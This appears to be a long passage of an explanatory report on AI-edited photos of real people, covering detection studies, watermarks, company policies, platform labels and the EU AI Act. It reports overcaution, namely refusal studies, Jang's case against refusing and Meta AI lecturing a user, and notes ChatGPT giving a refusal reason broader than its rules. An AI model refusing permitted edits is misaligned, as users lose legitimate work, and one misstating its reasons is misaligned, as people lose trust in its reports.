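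The size of an edit matters partly because these detectors resize each photo to a fixed format before analysing it. If a photo 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 400, a 60-pixel scar becomes 6 pixels long. Pandolfini and colleagues also think detectors trained on wholly synthetic pictures rely on traces spread across the whole image, which a small local edit doesn't leave.

Editors that redraw the whole photo do leave such traces, even if the requested change is tiny, but the traces vary by editor. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) describes detectors that were trained on edits by Nano Banana, Google's image editor, and learned mainly to recognise its trace rather than the edited content. On 4,893 edits by 18 other editors, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.60. Such a detector also can't tell a repainted wall from a narrower nose, because the trace covers the whole picture in both cases.

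Commercial detectors have missed partial edits too. In *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), Hive Moderation's detector identified only 55 of 100 partly edited photos as AI-made.

Pictures that have circulated online are even harder to classify. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used news reports, fact-checking sites and social media posts to collect 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures, plus 638 genuine photos of similar subjects. On average, ten conventional detectors caught 28% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine ones, while eight general-purpose vision-language models caught 52% and wrongly flagged 6%. The best of these models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged under 2%.

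Yu and colleagues had the source image for 20 of the edited pictures. For 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems tested accepted both versions as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photo and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone, and no system classified both versions correctly. Separately, 22 systems accepted a photo of Australian ministers with luxury-brand clothing added, and 23 accepted a picture in which AI had sharpened blurry footage and added facial details that the recording didn't show.

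Deepfake detectors may miss beauty retouching because they aren't designed to find it. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat skin smoothing, face brightening, face lifting and eye enlargement as interference that makes deepfakes harder to detect, much like subtitles or stickers. They report that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard laboratory collection managed 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. If retouching is only interference, a detector working as intended should classify a genuine face that an app has slimmed as real, so finding slimmed faces would require training a different detector.

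### Watermarks and provenance records

An AI company can mark pictures when its tool makes them, so others don't have to guess whether AI was used. An invisible watermark is a pattern of slight changes to the pixels that matching software can find later. Provenance metadata is a record stored in the file, which may name the camera or program and list the edits. Metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot doesn't copy it because it isn't part of the picture. A watermark can survive a screenshot, though further AI editing may damage it. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) found that survival depends on the watermarking method, and that one method, HSQR, stayed detectable after almost every edit.

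A missing watermark is weak evidence that a photo is unedited, because plenty of editing software doesn't add one. A watermark shows that the photo went through a certain company's tool, but not whether someone used the tool to repaint a wall or lighten a person's skin. Metadata can mislead in a similar way, as Meta found when it put "Made with AI" labels on lightly retouched photographs.

The White House's altered photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong became a public test of SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Google invites people to check for the watermark by asking its chatbot, Gemini. On 22 January 2026, journalists uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-saved copy of it, and Kristi Noem's version. They got three different answers, according to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026).

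Gemini's first answer was that Google's AI had probably generated or modified both copies of the White House picture, based on SynthID, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. After The Intercept published this, Google said it couldn't reproduce the result. When the journalists asked again, Gemini called the weeping picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. Less than an hour later, it answered that, according to SynthID, the image was not made with Google's AI.

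The second answer is probably better evidence about the chatbot than about the watermark, because Gemini didn't mention SynthID that time and its description fitted the other photo. The first and third answers contradict each other, so either SynthID or Gemini's account of it was wrong at least once. Outsiders couldn't easily check for the watermark without Google's tool, and Google didn't explain the discrepancy. The journalists also hadn't kept the exact wording of their first question. None of this was a reason to doubt that the picture was fake.

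Chatbots are unreliable even when no watermark is involved. For CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven AI models on ten genuine news photos, and each model called at least one AI-generated. Some gave different answers for a downloaded photo and a screenshot of it. In a 2026 trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in five months. In one, Grok said an edited picture of the British politician Andy Burnham was genuine. Google objected that the trial used outdated Gemini models, and OpenAI said the trial hadn't tested the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

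### What people notice

People aren't much better than classifiers at spotting edits. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017), Nightingale, Wade and Watson showed 707 people ten photos, half of them edited in ways that included airbrushing. Participants recognised about 60% of the edited photos, and often couldn't point to the change even when they were right. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) found across seven experiments that people did better with larger manipulations, but still did poorly overall.

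AI editing hasn't made altered photos easier to spot. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people correctly classified 71.6% of genuine photos and 63.8% of AI-edited ones. The editing tools had also slightly altered the photos outside the area they were supposed to change. Accuracy fell to 56.2% on versions that differed from the source only inside that area. It fell from 70.6% to 55.1% for portraits where the requested edit was away from the most eye-catching part, but barely changed for indoor scenes without faces. People had apparently been noticing unintended changes to the faces rather than the requested edits.

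For comparison, participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) were 54% accurate at telling real portraits from wholly AI-generated ones. Expertise doesn't seem to help much. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, evaluators caught only 38.5% of AI-edited laboratory images.

*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) helps explain why people miss edits. The study used webcams to record where 59 people looked while they judged whether photos contained AI edits. The edits covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the photo and were either plausible, such as replacing a dog with a cat, or implausible, such as replacing it with a toaster. Participants looked at the edited area in 1,381 of 1,704 viewings (81%) but gave the right answer in only about half. Larger edits drew more of their gaze, but plausibility affected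 their answers more than size did. The odds of a correct answer were roughly twice as high for implausible edits.

A smoothed cheek looks so plausible that people may well look straight at it and see nothing wrong. Deng suggests that platforms could leave AI labels off edits that attract little attention, to spare viewers pointless warnings. That would suit a deleted power line, but it would also exempt a scar removed from a photo in an injury claim, where the edit does harm because people don't notice it.

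Edits can also influence people who don't notice them. In *Your face looks the same as before, only prettier*, participants reliably noticed skin smoothing only at full strength, but they already judged faces more beautiful at 30%. In *Let's put a smile on that face*, altering only the mouth region of portraits consistently changed how people rated them. The portraits were computer-generated, yet only 6 of 112 participants suspected they might be artificial.

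### Comparing an edit with its source

An editing tool can avoid the detection problem by comparing the original photo with the edited one. Subtracting one from the other shows which pixels changed, but that isn't much help if the tool redrew nearly all of them. Developers therefore often use a vision-language model to describe the differences.

Vision-language models have been weak at comparing similar images. In *VLM-SubtleBench*, Kim, Lee and Park (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of very similar images, with questions such as which of two faces shows a stronger emotion. The best model scored more than 30 percentage points below people on questions about position, the order of events and camera viewpoint.

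Some newer models are much better, but they vary widely. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 multiple-choice questions about pairs of images. Each question offered one real difference, two false ones and "no difference". The questions about texture mostly used portraits that software had smoothed. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 87.6% of these right and GPT-5.4 got 83.1%, but Grok 4.3 got 15.3% and InternVL3.5-8B, a small model that anyone can download, got 3.4%. Random guessing would give 25%. The weakest models scored below that because they kept choosing "no difference", which was never correct. A company that used one of them to review edits would approve many portraits with smoothed skin.

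Even the good scores probably overstate how well these models would perform as reviewers. The right answer was always among the four options, whereas a reviewer would have to identify the change without a list. The smoothing also covered the whole photo, while a real edit might affect only the skin under Marta's eyes. Because every pair contained a difference, the test couldn't measure how often a model reports changes that aren't there. Such false reports are a real risk, since the AI judges in Seo and colleagues' audit reported about three times as much skin lightening as people did.

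### Safety filters in editing tools

A complete list of changes still doesn't show whether an edit is harmful. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how existing editing systems decide which requests to refuse. They paired nine instructions with each of 330 safe images and 330 unsafe ones, in categories such as violence, hate and deception. Some instructions were neutral, such as "improve the image quality", some asked the system to reduce harm by obscuring sensitive content, and others asked it to do something harmful. The table shows the share of requests that a Gemini model and a GPT model refused. Both models now have successors.

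| Request | Gemini refused | GPT refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any image | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harm-reducing instruction, unsafe image | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Neutral instruction, safe image | 10.6% | 6.8% |

The instruction affected refusals far more than the image did. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini refused 86.9% of requests with safe images and 87.3% with unsafe ones. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although an automatic text check had rated the two equally risky. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the system reacts to particular words rather than the meaning of the request.

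A filter that depends on alarming words or images will miss most harmful retouching. "Remove the scar" and "make her look more professional" are polite requests, and a hospital portrait is a safe image. The filter can also refuse people who have good reasons for an edit. Marta, for example, might want to brighten a photo of her own bruises so that a tribunal can see them. Yang and colleagues give a system credit for refusing a neutral edit to an unsafe image, though they admit that this is debatable.

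Researchers who build these filters have trouble agreeing on what to include. *SafeEditor* (2025) left political images out of its list of unsafe content because how they are interpreted under safety guidelines depends on context. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political images, while Gemini allowed 34.8%.

Examples of harmful edits are also hard to produce for testing. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) examined whether classifiers adjust when a policy changes. The plan was to use an AI editor to make safe images harmful and harmful images safe, but the editor wouldn't produce explicitly harmful content, so only the harmful-to-safe edits were possible. That refusal was reasonable, but it leaves researchers with fewer examples of how a harmless photo becomes a harmful one.

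### Harm that no pixel shows

Marta might upload a portrait of herself and type "remove the dark circles" to get a picture for her mother. A hospital's lawyer might upload the same portrait with the same instruction to get a picture for court. A classifier that has only the instruction, the source image and the edited photo must give both requests the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. If 99 of every 100 such requests are innocent, the most accurate policy is to allow them all, which misses every harmful one. Better training can't help, because the classifier's inputs don't include the purpose of the edit.

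Some of the information a classifier needs may be in the caption. In Yu and colleagues' test, the general-purpose models' detection rate for fakes was 13 percentage points lower when they had only the picture instead of the whole post. It was 45 points lower on 12 posts where the surrounding material included both a sign of AI and a description of the supposed event. A caption can also show whether a picture like Dan's wheelchair edit is meant as mockery. But usually only the platform has the caption and only the editing tool has the source image. Neither is likely to have information about whether Marta agreed to the edit.

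Developers often teach a classifier what counts as harmful with examples that people have labeled, and those people disagree too. Without a caption, one rater may imagine the image in a birthday card and another may imagine it in a smear campaign. Raters may also see the same face differently, as Obama's supporters and opponents did when they chose the photos that best represented him. Even raters who agree on the facts can disagree about whether a joke with a wheelchair wrongs Omar.

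More context and clearer rules would settle only some of these disputes. If 60 of 100 raters call an edit harmful, the developers will probably label it harmful, and a classifier that reproduces that label will still contradict the other 40. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this disagreement, because it is calculated as if the majority's answer were the truth.

### False alarms among a million edits

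Harmful edits are probably a small minority, which causes trouble even for a fairly accurate classifier. Take an invented example in which people make one million edits and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are harmful. A classifier catches 80% of the harmful edits and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 4,000 edits and wrongly flags 5% of 995,000, which is 49,750. Of the 53,750 flagged edits, only 7.4% are harmful:

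share of flags that are correct = (0.005 × 0.80) / (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 0.074

These error rates are optimistic compared with the 28% and 12% that conventional detectors averaged in Yu and colleagues' test, which involved only spotting AI pictures, not judging harm.

The table shows the effect of some improvements. People do the second review, and they uphold 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false alarms.

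| System | Edits flagged | Harmful edits among them | Share of flags that are correct | Harmful edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 53,750 | 4,000 | 7.4% | 1,000 |
| Catches 95% of harmful edits | 54,500 | 4,750 | 8.7% | 250 |
| Wrongly flags only 1% of harmless edits | 13,950 | 4,000 | 28.7% | 1,000 |
| Original classifier plus second review | 8,575 | 3,600 | 42.0% | 1,400 |
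| 1% false alarms plus second review | 4,595 | 3,600 | 78.3% | 1,400 |

Catching more harmful edits barely changes the share of flags that are correct, because false alarms still vastly outnumber correct flags. Reducing false alarms raises that share much more and shortens human review. At one minute per flagged edit, reviewers would need about 900 hours to check the original classifier's output, but only about 230 hours if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless edits.

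The second review rejects some correct flags, so more harmful edits get through. Its benefit also depends on reviewers having information that the classifier lacked. If they see only the same edited photo, they are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and the 42% in the table would be too optimistic. A source image or a message from the person shown would help them more than extra time examining the edited photo.

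Starting with edits that their subjects have complained about also helps, because harmful edits should be more common among them. Suppose 20% of 10,000 reported edits are harmful. The original classifier would correctly flag 1,600 edits and wrongly flag 400, so 80% of its flags would be correct. But people can report only the pictures they see. Marta passes the recruitment poster on her way to work, but she might never know if a hospital in another city used a lighter-skinned version of her face in a leaflet.

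## What do AI companies' rules say, and what do their tools do?

The leaflet would not exist if the editing tool had refused to lighten Marta's skin. AI companies publish rules on what users may do with their tools and build filters to enforce those rules. The rules mostly cover sexual images, fraud and harassment, so it is often unclear how they apply to edits that narrow a nose or remove a scar. The filters also let through some edits that the rules forbid.

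Companies can't check each edit with the person shown. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one in a hundred were an edit to a photo of someone other than the requester, OpenAI would have to contact 40 million subjects a week.

### OpenAI's rule on likeness

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar people from using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An edit breaks this rule only if the subject hasn't agreed and the result could pass for genuine. Other rules prohibit harassment, defamation, deceit, impersonation and political campaigning. The table shows how these rules apply to some familiar cases.

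| Edit | Subject agreed? | Could pass for genuine? | Likeness rule | Other rule that might apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta removes her own dark circles for her mother | Yes | Yes | Not broken | None |
| Marta deepens them before filing her complaint | Yes | Yes | Not broken | Deceit |
| The recruitment office lightens her skin | No | Yes | Broken | Perhaps deceit |
| Dan makes her look drunk and labels it as AI | No | Not in the group chat | Probably not broken | Harassment |
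| A pupil makes a classmate look fatter as an obvious joke | No | No | Probably not broken | Stigmatising a minor's appearance |

The last row relies on the only rule that mentions appearance, which forbids "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors". Adults have no equivalent protection. If the classmate were 19, someone would have to argue that the joke amounted to harassment, which is harder to show for a single picture. The policies don't mention skin tone, apparent race or disability in connection with edited photos. The ban on political campaigning would cover an attack mailer like the one showing Zohran Mamdani, without anyone having to decide what a longer beard implies.

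The largest gap in the rules concerns edits that are labelled as AI-made. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a picture that the French politician Julien Odoul posted in September 2026. Another politician had shared a photo of an unknown woman crossing a street in a hijab and a long dress. Odoul replied with a version that showed her with uncovered hair, a sleeveless top and trousers. He captioned it "Liberté française!" and noted that it was made with AI. OpenAI's likeness rule might have allowed the picture if he had used ChatGPT, because his disclosure makes it doubtful that the picture could "confuse authenticity". The woman's complaint would be about dignity, and she would have to rely on the rule against harassment.

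OpenAI's earlier guidance was much stricter. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited editing pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent", whether or not the result could mislead anyone. Taken literally, that would stop a wedding guest from brightening a group photo until everyone in it had agreed. The rule also fitted poorly with OpenAI's treatment of public figures. ChatGPT could often depict them from a written description unless they had asked OpenAI not to, so a user could often generate a new picture of a minister without the permission required to crop an existing one. The current Usage policies don't contain the blanket ban, and their narrower wording is easier to defend.

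Neither version reliably stops people. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* describes an altered photo of Britain's home secretary. An Associated Press photographer took the original outside 10 Downing Street in February, and someone added a green coat and a keffiyeh worn as a hijab. The altered picture carried a SynthID watermark indicating it came from OpenAI's tools. Unless Mahmood agreed to it, the edit clearly breaks the likeness rule, because it was realistic enough to need a fact check.

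### Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy covers its Gemini models. As quoted by SmarterArticles, it bans content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery or violates other people's rights, including privacy. It also bans "harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others". The word "insulting" makes it broader than OpenAI's rule, because a single demeaning picture can be an insult even if it isn't harassment. The December 2024 version prohibited impersonating a living or dead person to deceive others, unless the user disclosed the impersonation.

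xAI, Grok's developer, published a shorter acceptable use policy in January 2025. It barred pornographic depictions of real people and violations of their privacy or right of publicity (the right to control commercial use of one's identity). A year later, after users had prompted Grok to undress women in photos, X announced measures against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The measures applied to all users, including paying subscribers, but didn't cover most other changes to a person's appearance. WIRED had reviewed 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January and found that in about 5% of them, users had got Grok to remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing or to dress her in it. The new restriction wouldn't cover dressing a stranger in a sari or a burqa, because that doesn't show her in revealing clothing.

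Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models, which developers can download and build into their own products, prohibited harassment and also impersonation without consent or legal right. Smith mentions a backlash in July 2026 over an update to Meta's own products that affected who could generate people's images. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy barred users from harassing, humiliating or impersonating people. That matters less for photos, because its Claude model doesn't generate or edit images.

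All five companies have written rules against sexual exploitation of children, and OpenAI's go furthest in protecting minors from comments on their looks. Consent appears mostly in rules about sexual images and impersonation. SmarterArticles suggests this is because AI companies usually borrow the categories in their image policies from existing law and from social media platforms' practice, where campaigns against "revenge porn" made intimate imagery the most developed category. No comparable campaign produced a standard category for lightened skin or erased scars.

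Companies have some reason to leave appearance out of their rules. A rule against changing skin tone might lead a filter to block colour correction, and a rule against removing scars would stop people from removing their own. General words like "insulting" can also cover cases that nobody foresaw. But a user who wants to know whether she may slim her sister in a family photo will learn almost nothing from these policies, and the sister will struggle to name a rule that the edit broke.

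### Joanne Jang's argument for fewer refusals

Joanne Jang led OpenAI's work on model behaviour when ChatGPT gained GPT-4o image generation in March 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, she gave a reason why the company allows some changes to a person's looks. She wrote that the model had previously refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier", and she thought these refusals unintentionally implied that the traits were "inherently offensive".

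The inference is a good one if the tool allows similar changes. Suppose it will make a man thinner, taller or blond but won't make him heavier. The photo and the kind of request are the same each time, so the user will conclude that the tool treats heaviness as objectionable, and a heavy user would have reason to feel insulted.

But this is an argument for treating traits alike, and a company could do that by refusing more. Refusing to change a stranger's weight in either direction would imply nothing about heaviness. Jang therefore needs further reasons to prefer permission, and she gives three. She argues that employees of AI companies shouldn't be "the arbiters" of what people may create, that hypothetical worst cases tend to obscure the value of everyday uses, and that refusals have downsides nobody sees, because the pictures never get made. These are reasonable points about creative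 freedom, but they are weaker when the picture shows someone else, since that person gets none of the creative benefit.

The argument is strongest for invented people. A novelist who wants a heavier detective harms nobody, nor does a user who wants a character to look Korean. With a photo, it also matters who is asking, about whom, and why. A man with a Korean mother might ask for "more Asian" eyes because an earlier edit had rounded his, while a schoolboy might type the same words over a classmate's photo to mock her. As with Dan's wheelchair picture, a tool could reject the schoolboy's request as mockery without implying anything about the trait.

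Jang could reply that the tool usually can't tell the man from the schoolboy, and that most such requests are probably innocent. But wrongly refusing the man does less harm than wrongly helping the schoolboy, because the man can explain that the face is his and try again, while the classmate can't make her schoolmates forget the picture. Jang's reply is more convincing for a change of weight in a holiday photo than for a change that people commonly use to ridicule a group.

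By her reasoning, if refusing a request implies a judgement about a trait, complying with one can too. Someone who asks a tool to "remove the scar" has chosen what to change, but a request to make a scarred person "normal" leaves the tool to determine which feature is abnormal. Removing the scar treats it as abnormal, a judgement that OpenAI would presumably not want to endorse.

For public figures, Jang announced an opt-out list, so that OpenAI wouldn't have to decide who was important enough to protect. A reader commenting on the post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. Extending the list to them would be difficult. A model can draw a president from a written request only if it has learned what he looks like, so blocking his name is largely effective. But it can edit Marta's photo without knowing anything about her. To honour an opt-out from her, OpenAI would have to store a face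 embedding for her and compare it with every face that users upload. She might reasonably prefer an occasional unwanted edit to having OpenAI store her facial data.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested there was more to the change than Jang described. xAI's Grok 3 had almost no restrictions on images at the time, and AI companies were under political pressure to be "less woke". Jang herself expected some people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards. Commercial motives would help explain why the company found her argument persuasive, but they don't make the argument wrong.

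OpenAI's present policy is consistent with Jang's position. The Usage policies don't forbid an edit simply because it makes an adult look heavier or more Asian. The rules on likeness, harassment and deceit set the limits, and minors get extra protection. Jang, too, had wanted tighter guardrails for minors.

### How OpenAI puts its rules into practice

A written rule has no effect on a picture until software applies it. In a September 2026 safety report on the image model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, OpenAI describes four checks, which work roughly like this:

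1. One check looks at the request and can block it before the system generates anything.
2. A classifier looks at the uploaded photo and can keep it from reaching the image model.
3. Another check considers the photo and the request together, to catch malicious edits.
4. A last check examines the finished picture.

The third check matters most for retouching. "Make him look sicker" and a photo of a politician are each unremarkable alone, but together they suggest a false rumour about his health. This check should also reduce the reliance on wording that Yang, Wu and colleagues found in a GPT model, though it can't reveal what a picture is for.

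In its report on ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI also describes moving from matching pictures against a list of categories to a "more outcome-based evaluation of real harmful-output risk". This fits Jang's aim of preventing real harm instead of avoiding sensitive subjects. But the effects of a small edit mostly occur after the picture leaves the tool, so an evaluator looking at the output has to guess at them.

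Sora, OpenAI's video generator, gave people the most direct control over their appearance. Users could create a "character" from their own face and voice and decide who else could use it. They could see every video that included their character, even other people's drafts, and withdraw permission at any time. A stricter setting limited "major changes to your appearance" and embarrassing situations. Letting the subject choose suits edits that some people would enjoy and others would hate, but it works only for people who have created a character, and only when the requester uses that character.

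OpenAI required users who uploaded ordinary photos of family and friends to Sora to attest that the people shown had consented. Attesting takes one click, so the requirement wouldn't have stopped Dan. But it would have made him consider whether he had permission, and he couldn't have claimed afterward that nobody asked.

### What the tools did when journalists tried them

In autumn 2026, BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences and the instruction "make this person normal". Tech Times UK reports that in the first test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the visible differences and left features such as clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused, emphasising identity and representation in their replies. Gemini then refused to edit a second photograph, while ChatGPT and Grok again complied.

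The unchanged clothes and hair rule out the most charitable explanation, that the tools interpreted "normal" as something like ordinary clothes or a neutral pose. All three treated the person's skin or face as the thing that needed correcting, much like the X user who asked Grok to "fix" Katie Piper's face. Identity drift, which may explain Rhiannon Morgan's newsletter photo, does not explain these edits, because the request invited the change.

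Gizmodo had run a similar test in January, after the White House posted its picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears. According to Particle.news' *White House Defends AI-Altered Photo of Activist, Raising Misinformation and Accountability Fears*, Gemini and ChatGPT would create the crying edit, while Claude and Microsoft's Copilot refused.

Reuters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama for the sexualised edits, short of nudity, that it had already tried on Grok. All three declined every request. ChatGPT's stated reason for one refusal was that editing someone's image without consent is wrong, "especially in a way that alters their clothing or appearance".

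| Tool | "Normal" edit (BBC Wales) | Crying edit (Gizmodo) | Sexualised edits (Reuters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Complied twice | Complied | Declined |
| Gemini | Complied, then refused | Complied | Declined |
| Grok | Complied twice | Not in the test | Complied with some |
| Meta AI or Llama | Refused | Not in the test | Declined |
| Copilot | Not in the test | Refused | Not in the test |
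| Claude | Refused | Refused | Not in the test |

Claude's refusals aren't comparable with the others because Claude couldn't have produced the pictures. They show how the model responds to the request, but refusing has little downside when the model can't make the edit. Anthropic has never had to find out how many users with scars of their own would be annoyed by a refusal.

The reason ChatGPT gave Reuters for refusing applies equally to the BBC's photographs, in which it altered people's appearance without objection. The simplest explanation is that the sexual nature of the request triggered the refusal, and the model then gave a broader justification than its rules support. OpenAI may also have changed its filters between the tests. Either way, a chatbot's explanation for a refusal is poor evidence of its company's policy.

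ChatGPT and Copilot responded differently even though Microsoft has used OpenAI's image models in its products. If Copilot was using one here, its refusal came from Microsoft's own instructions and filters, and the two companies set different limits on much the same technology. Jaymie Thomas of AI Wales told the BBC that companies are left to decide for themselves which edits to permit.

None of these tests was large enough to rank the tools. BBC Wales used only two photographs, and Gizmodo tested only one kind of edit. A tool that refused half of all requests to make someone "normal" would still comply twice in a row a quarter of the time, so ChatGPT and Grok may be less consistent than they look. Gemini's one edit and one refusal are compatible with almost any refusal rate. A tester would need about 90 attempts with each tool to distinguish a 70% compliance rate from a 50% one. The tests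 do show that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could all make the edit, and that nothing reliably stopped them.

The wording of the requests also limits what the results show, since a politer request such as "remove the birthmark" might have gotten a different response. None of the reported requests came from someone who said the face was their own. Meta AI's refusal seems admirable when a stranger is asking, but someone curious about her own face might find a lecture on the importance of representation hard to bear.

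### When platforms want a label

Even if an AI tool allows an edit, the platform where the photo is posted may require a label. The main platforms set their rules in 2023 and 2024, and each had to decide which edits were too minor to label.

In March 2024, YouTube announced that creators had to disclose altered or synthetic content that viewers could mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. Its examples included making a real person appear to say or do something they hadn't. YouTube exempted clearly unrealistic content and minor changes such as colour adjustment, background blur and beauty filters. For most videos, the label appeared in the description, but videos on topics such as health, elections and news had a more prominent label on the video itself.

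The exemption is sensible for a creator who smooths her own skin, since a label on half of all make-up tutorials would soon become meaningless. But it depends on the kind of tool, and many beauty filters also lighten skin and narrow noses. A creator could run one over footage of a rival, give viewers a false idea of the rival's looks, and still say that she had used only a beauty filter.

TikTok required a label on realistic content that AI had generated or significantly edited. Its guidance at the time did not count minor corrections, such as cropping and colour changes, as significant. An edit was significant if it showed the main subject doing or saying something they hadn't, or altered their appearance so much that they were no longer recognisable, as in a face swap. TikTok also banned realistic AI likenesses of private adults without their permission, and of anyone under 18.

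Recognisability is the wrong test for misrepresentation, because an edit can mislead viewers about a person only if they still recognise her. Under the recognisability test, a face swap needed a label but a lighter complexion didn't. The ban on unauthorised likenesses would have helped a private person like Marta if TikTok had treated a retouched photo as an AI likeness of her, but it didn't protect public figures.

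Meta tried to rely less on judgement. From May 2024, it put a "Made with AI" label on Facebook and Instagram pictures if the person posting disclosed AI use or the file's metadata recorded it. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Using Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a speck of dust could lead to the same label as generating the whole scene, because Meta's system detected the use of an AI tool from the metadata but didn't weigh how much the tool had done.

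Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. The new label was more accurate for a retouched photo, but less informative. In September, the company moved the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited, and kept it in plain view for pictures that AI had generated. This addressed the photographers' complaint, but it also meant that a real photo with added tears would carry a less visible label than an AI-generated landscape, although the photo is far more likely to harm someone.

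| Edit to a real person's photo | YouTube, 2024 | TikTok, 2024 | Meta, after September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speck of dust removed | No disclosure | No label | In the menu, if metadata records AI |
| Skin smoothed | No disclosure | Probably no label | In the menu, if metadata records AI |
| Skin much lighter, face recognisable | Unclear | Probably no label | In the menu, if metadata records AI |
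| Tears added | Disclosure | Probably a label | In the menu, if metadata records AI |

Every entry in Meta's column is the same because its system recorded how someone made the edit, while YouTube and TikTok asked the person posting what the edit showed. Their question is closer to what viewers need, but it relies on an honest answer. Metadata doesn't depend on the poster's honesty, but taking a screenshot removes it, and if someone had painted the tears in the weeping picture by hand, the metadata would never have shown AI use.

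## Where do laws draw the line between retouching and deception?

When Meta began reading the AI records in photo metadata in 2024, adding them was mostly voluntary. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI image editors to mark the output, and professional users to label some of the results. Both duties have to exempt ordinary retouching, or nearly every published portrait would carry a warning. Lawmakers in India, California and Denmark also had to separate retouching from deception, and they did so in different ways.

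### The AI Act's two tests

The first duty falls on the provider, the company that offers an AI system under its own name. It must mark pictures so that software can recognise them as AI-generated or AI-edited, though the mark can be invisible to people. Two exceptions matter for retouching. The provider needn't mark a picture if the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or if it does "not substantially alter the input data" or its "semantics", meaning what the picture conveys.

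The second duty applies to deployers, the Act's term for people or organisations that use an AI system professionally. They must visibly disclose deep fakes. An AI-edited picture is a deep fake if it resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), the resemblance requirement demands a high level of similarity. Almost all retouched portraits meet it. A photo of Marta with smoother skin is more like her than almost anything an AI could draw from scratch. So the decision depends on whether the picture falsely appears authentic or truthful. The Commission takes authenticity to concern where a picture came from and how it was made, and truthfulness to concern the facts it conveys.

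A strict reading of the definition would make every undetectable AI touch-up a deep fake, since the picture looks like an unaltered photo and isn't one. The Commission avoids this by excluding changes that hardly affect how a viewer judges the content.

The two tests can produce different results for the same picture. The provider's software has to add or omit the hidden mark without information about where the picture will appear. The deployer usually has that information and must consider the setting and likely audience. An edit may therefore need a hidden mark but no visible label.

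According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, and nobody has to label pictures generated before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Faces, skin, age and bodies in the guidelines

The Act doesn't define standard editing, so the guidelines' examples matter a lot. The table lists those that concern a person's appearance.

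| Example in the guidelines | Duty | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Minor colour adjustments, lightening, darkening or sharpening | Mark | Exempt |
| Removing red-eye caused by a flash | Mark | Exempt |
| Pixelating or blurring faces | Mark | Exempt |
| Other non-substantive cosmetic or technical edits | Mark | Exempt |
| Replacing a face or substantially modifying it | Mark | Required |
| Altering a person's body shape or skin colour | Mark | Required |
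| Extreme lightening or darkening that changes the meaning | Mark | Required |
| Composite pictures that change how people are represented | Mark | Required |
| Cosmetic adjustments and enhancements | Label | May be too minor, depending on context |
| Making an actor look younger, or creating a digital replica | Label | Likely to be required, in a lighter form for evidently artistic films |

The guidelines mention skin colour and body shape only in the examples for providers, and age only in connection with films. No example deals with scars, wheelchairs, tears or beauty filters. Most of the deep fakes in the guidelines are wholly invented scenes, such as a politician giving a speech or a chief executive congratulating the staff.

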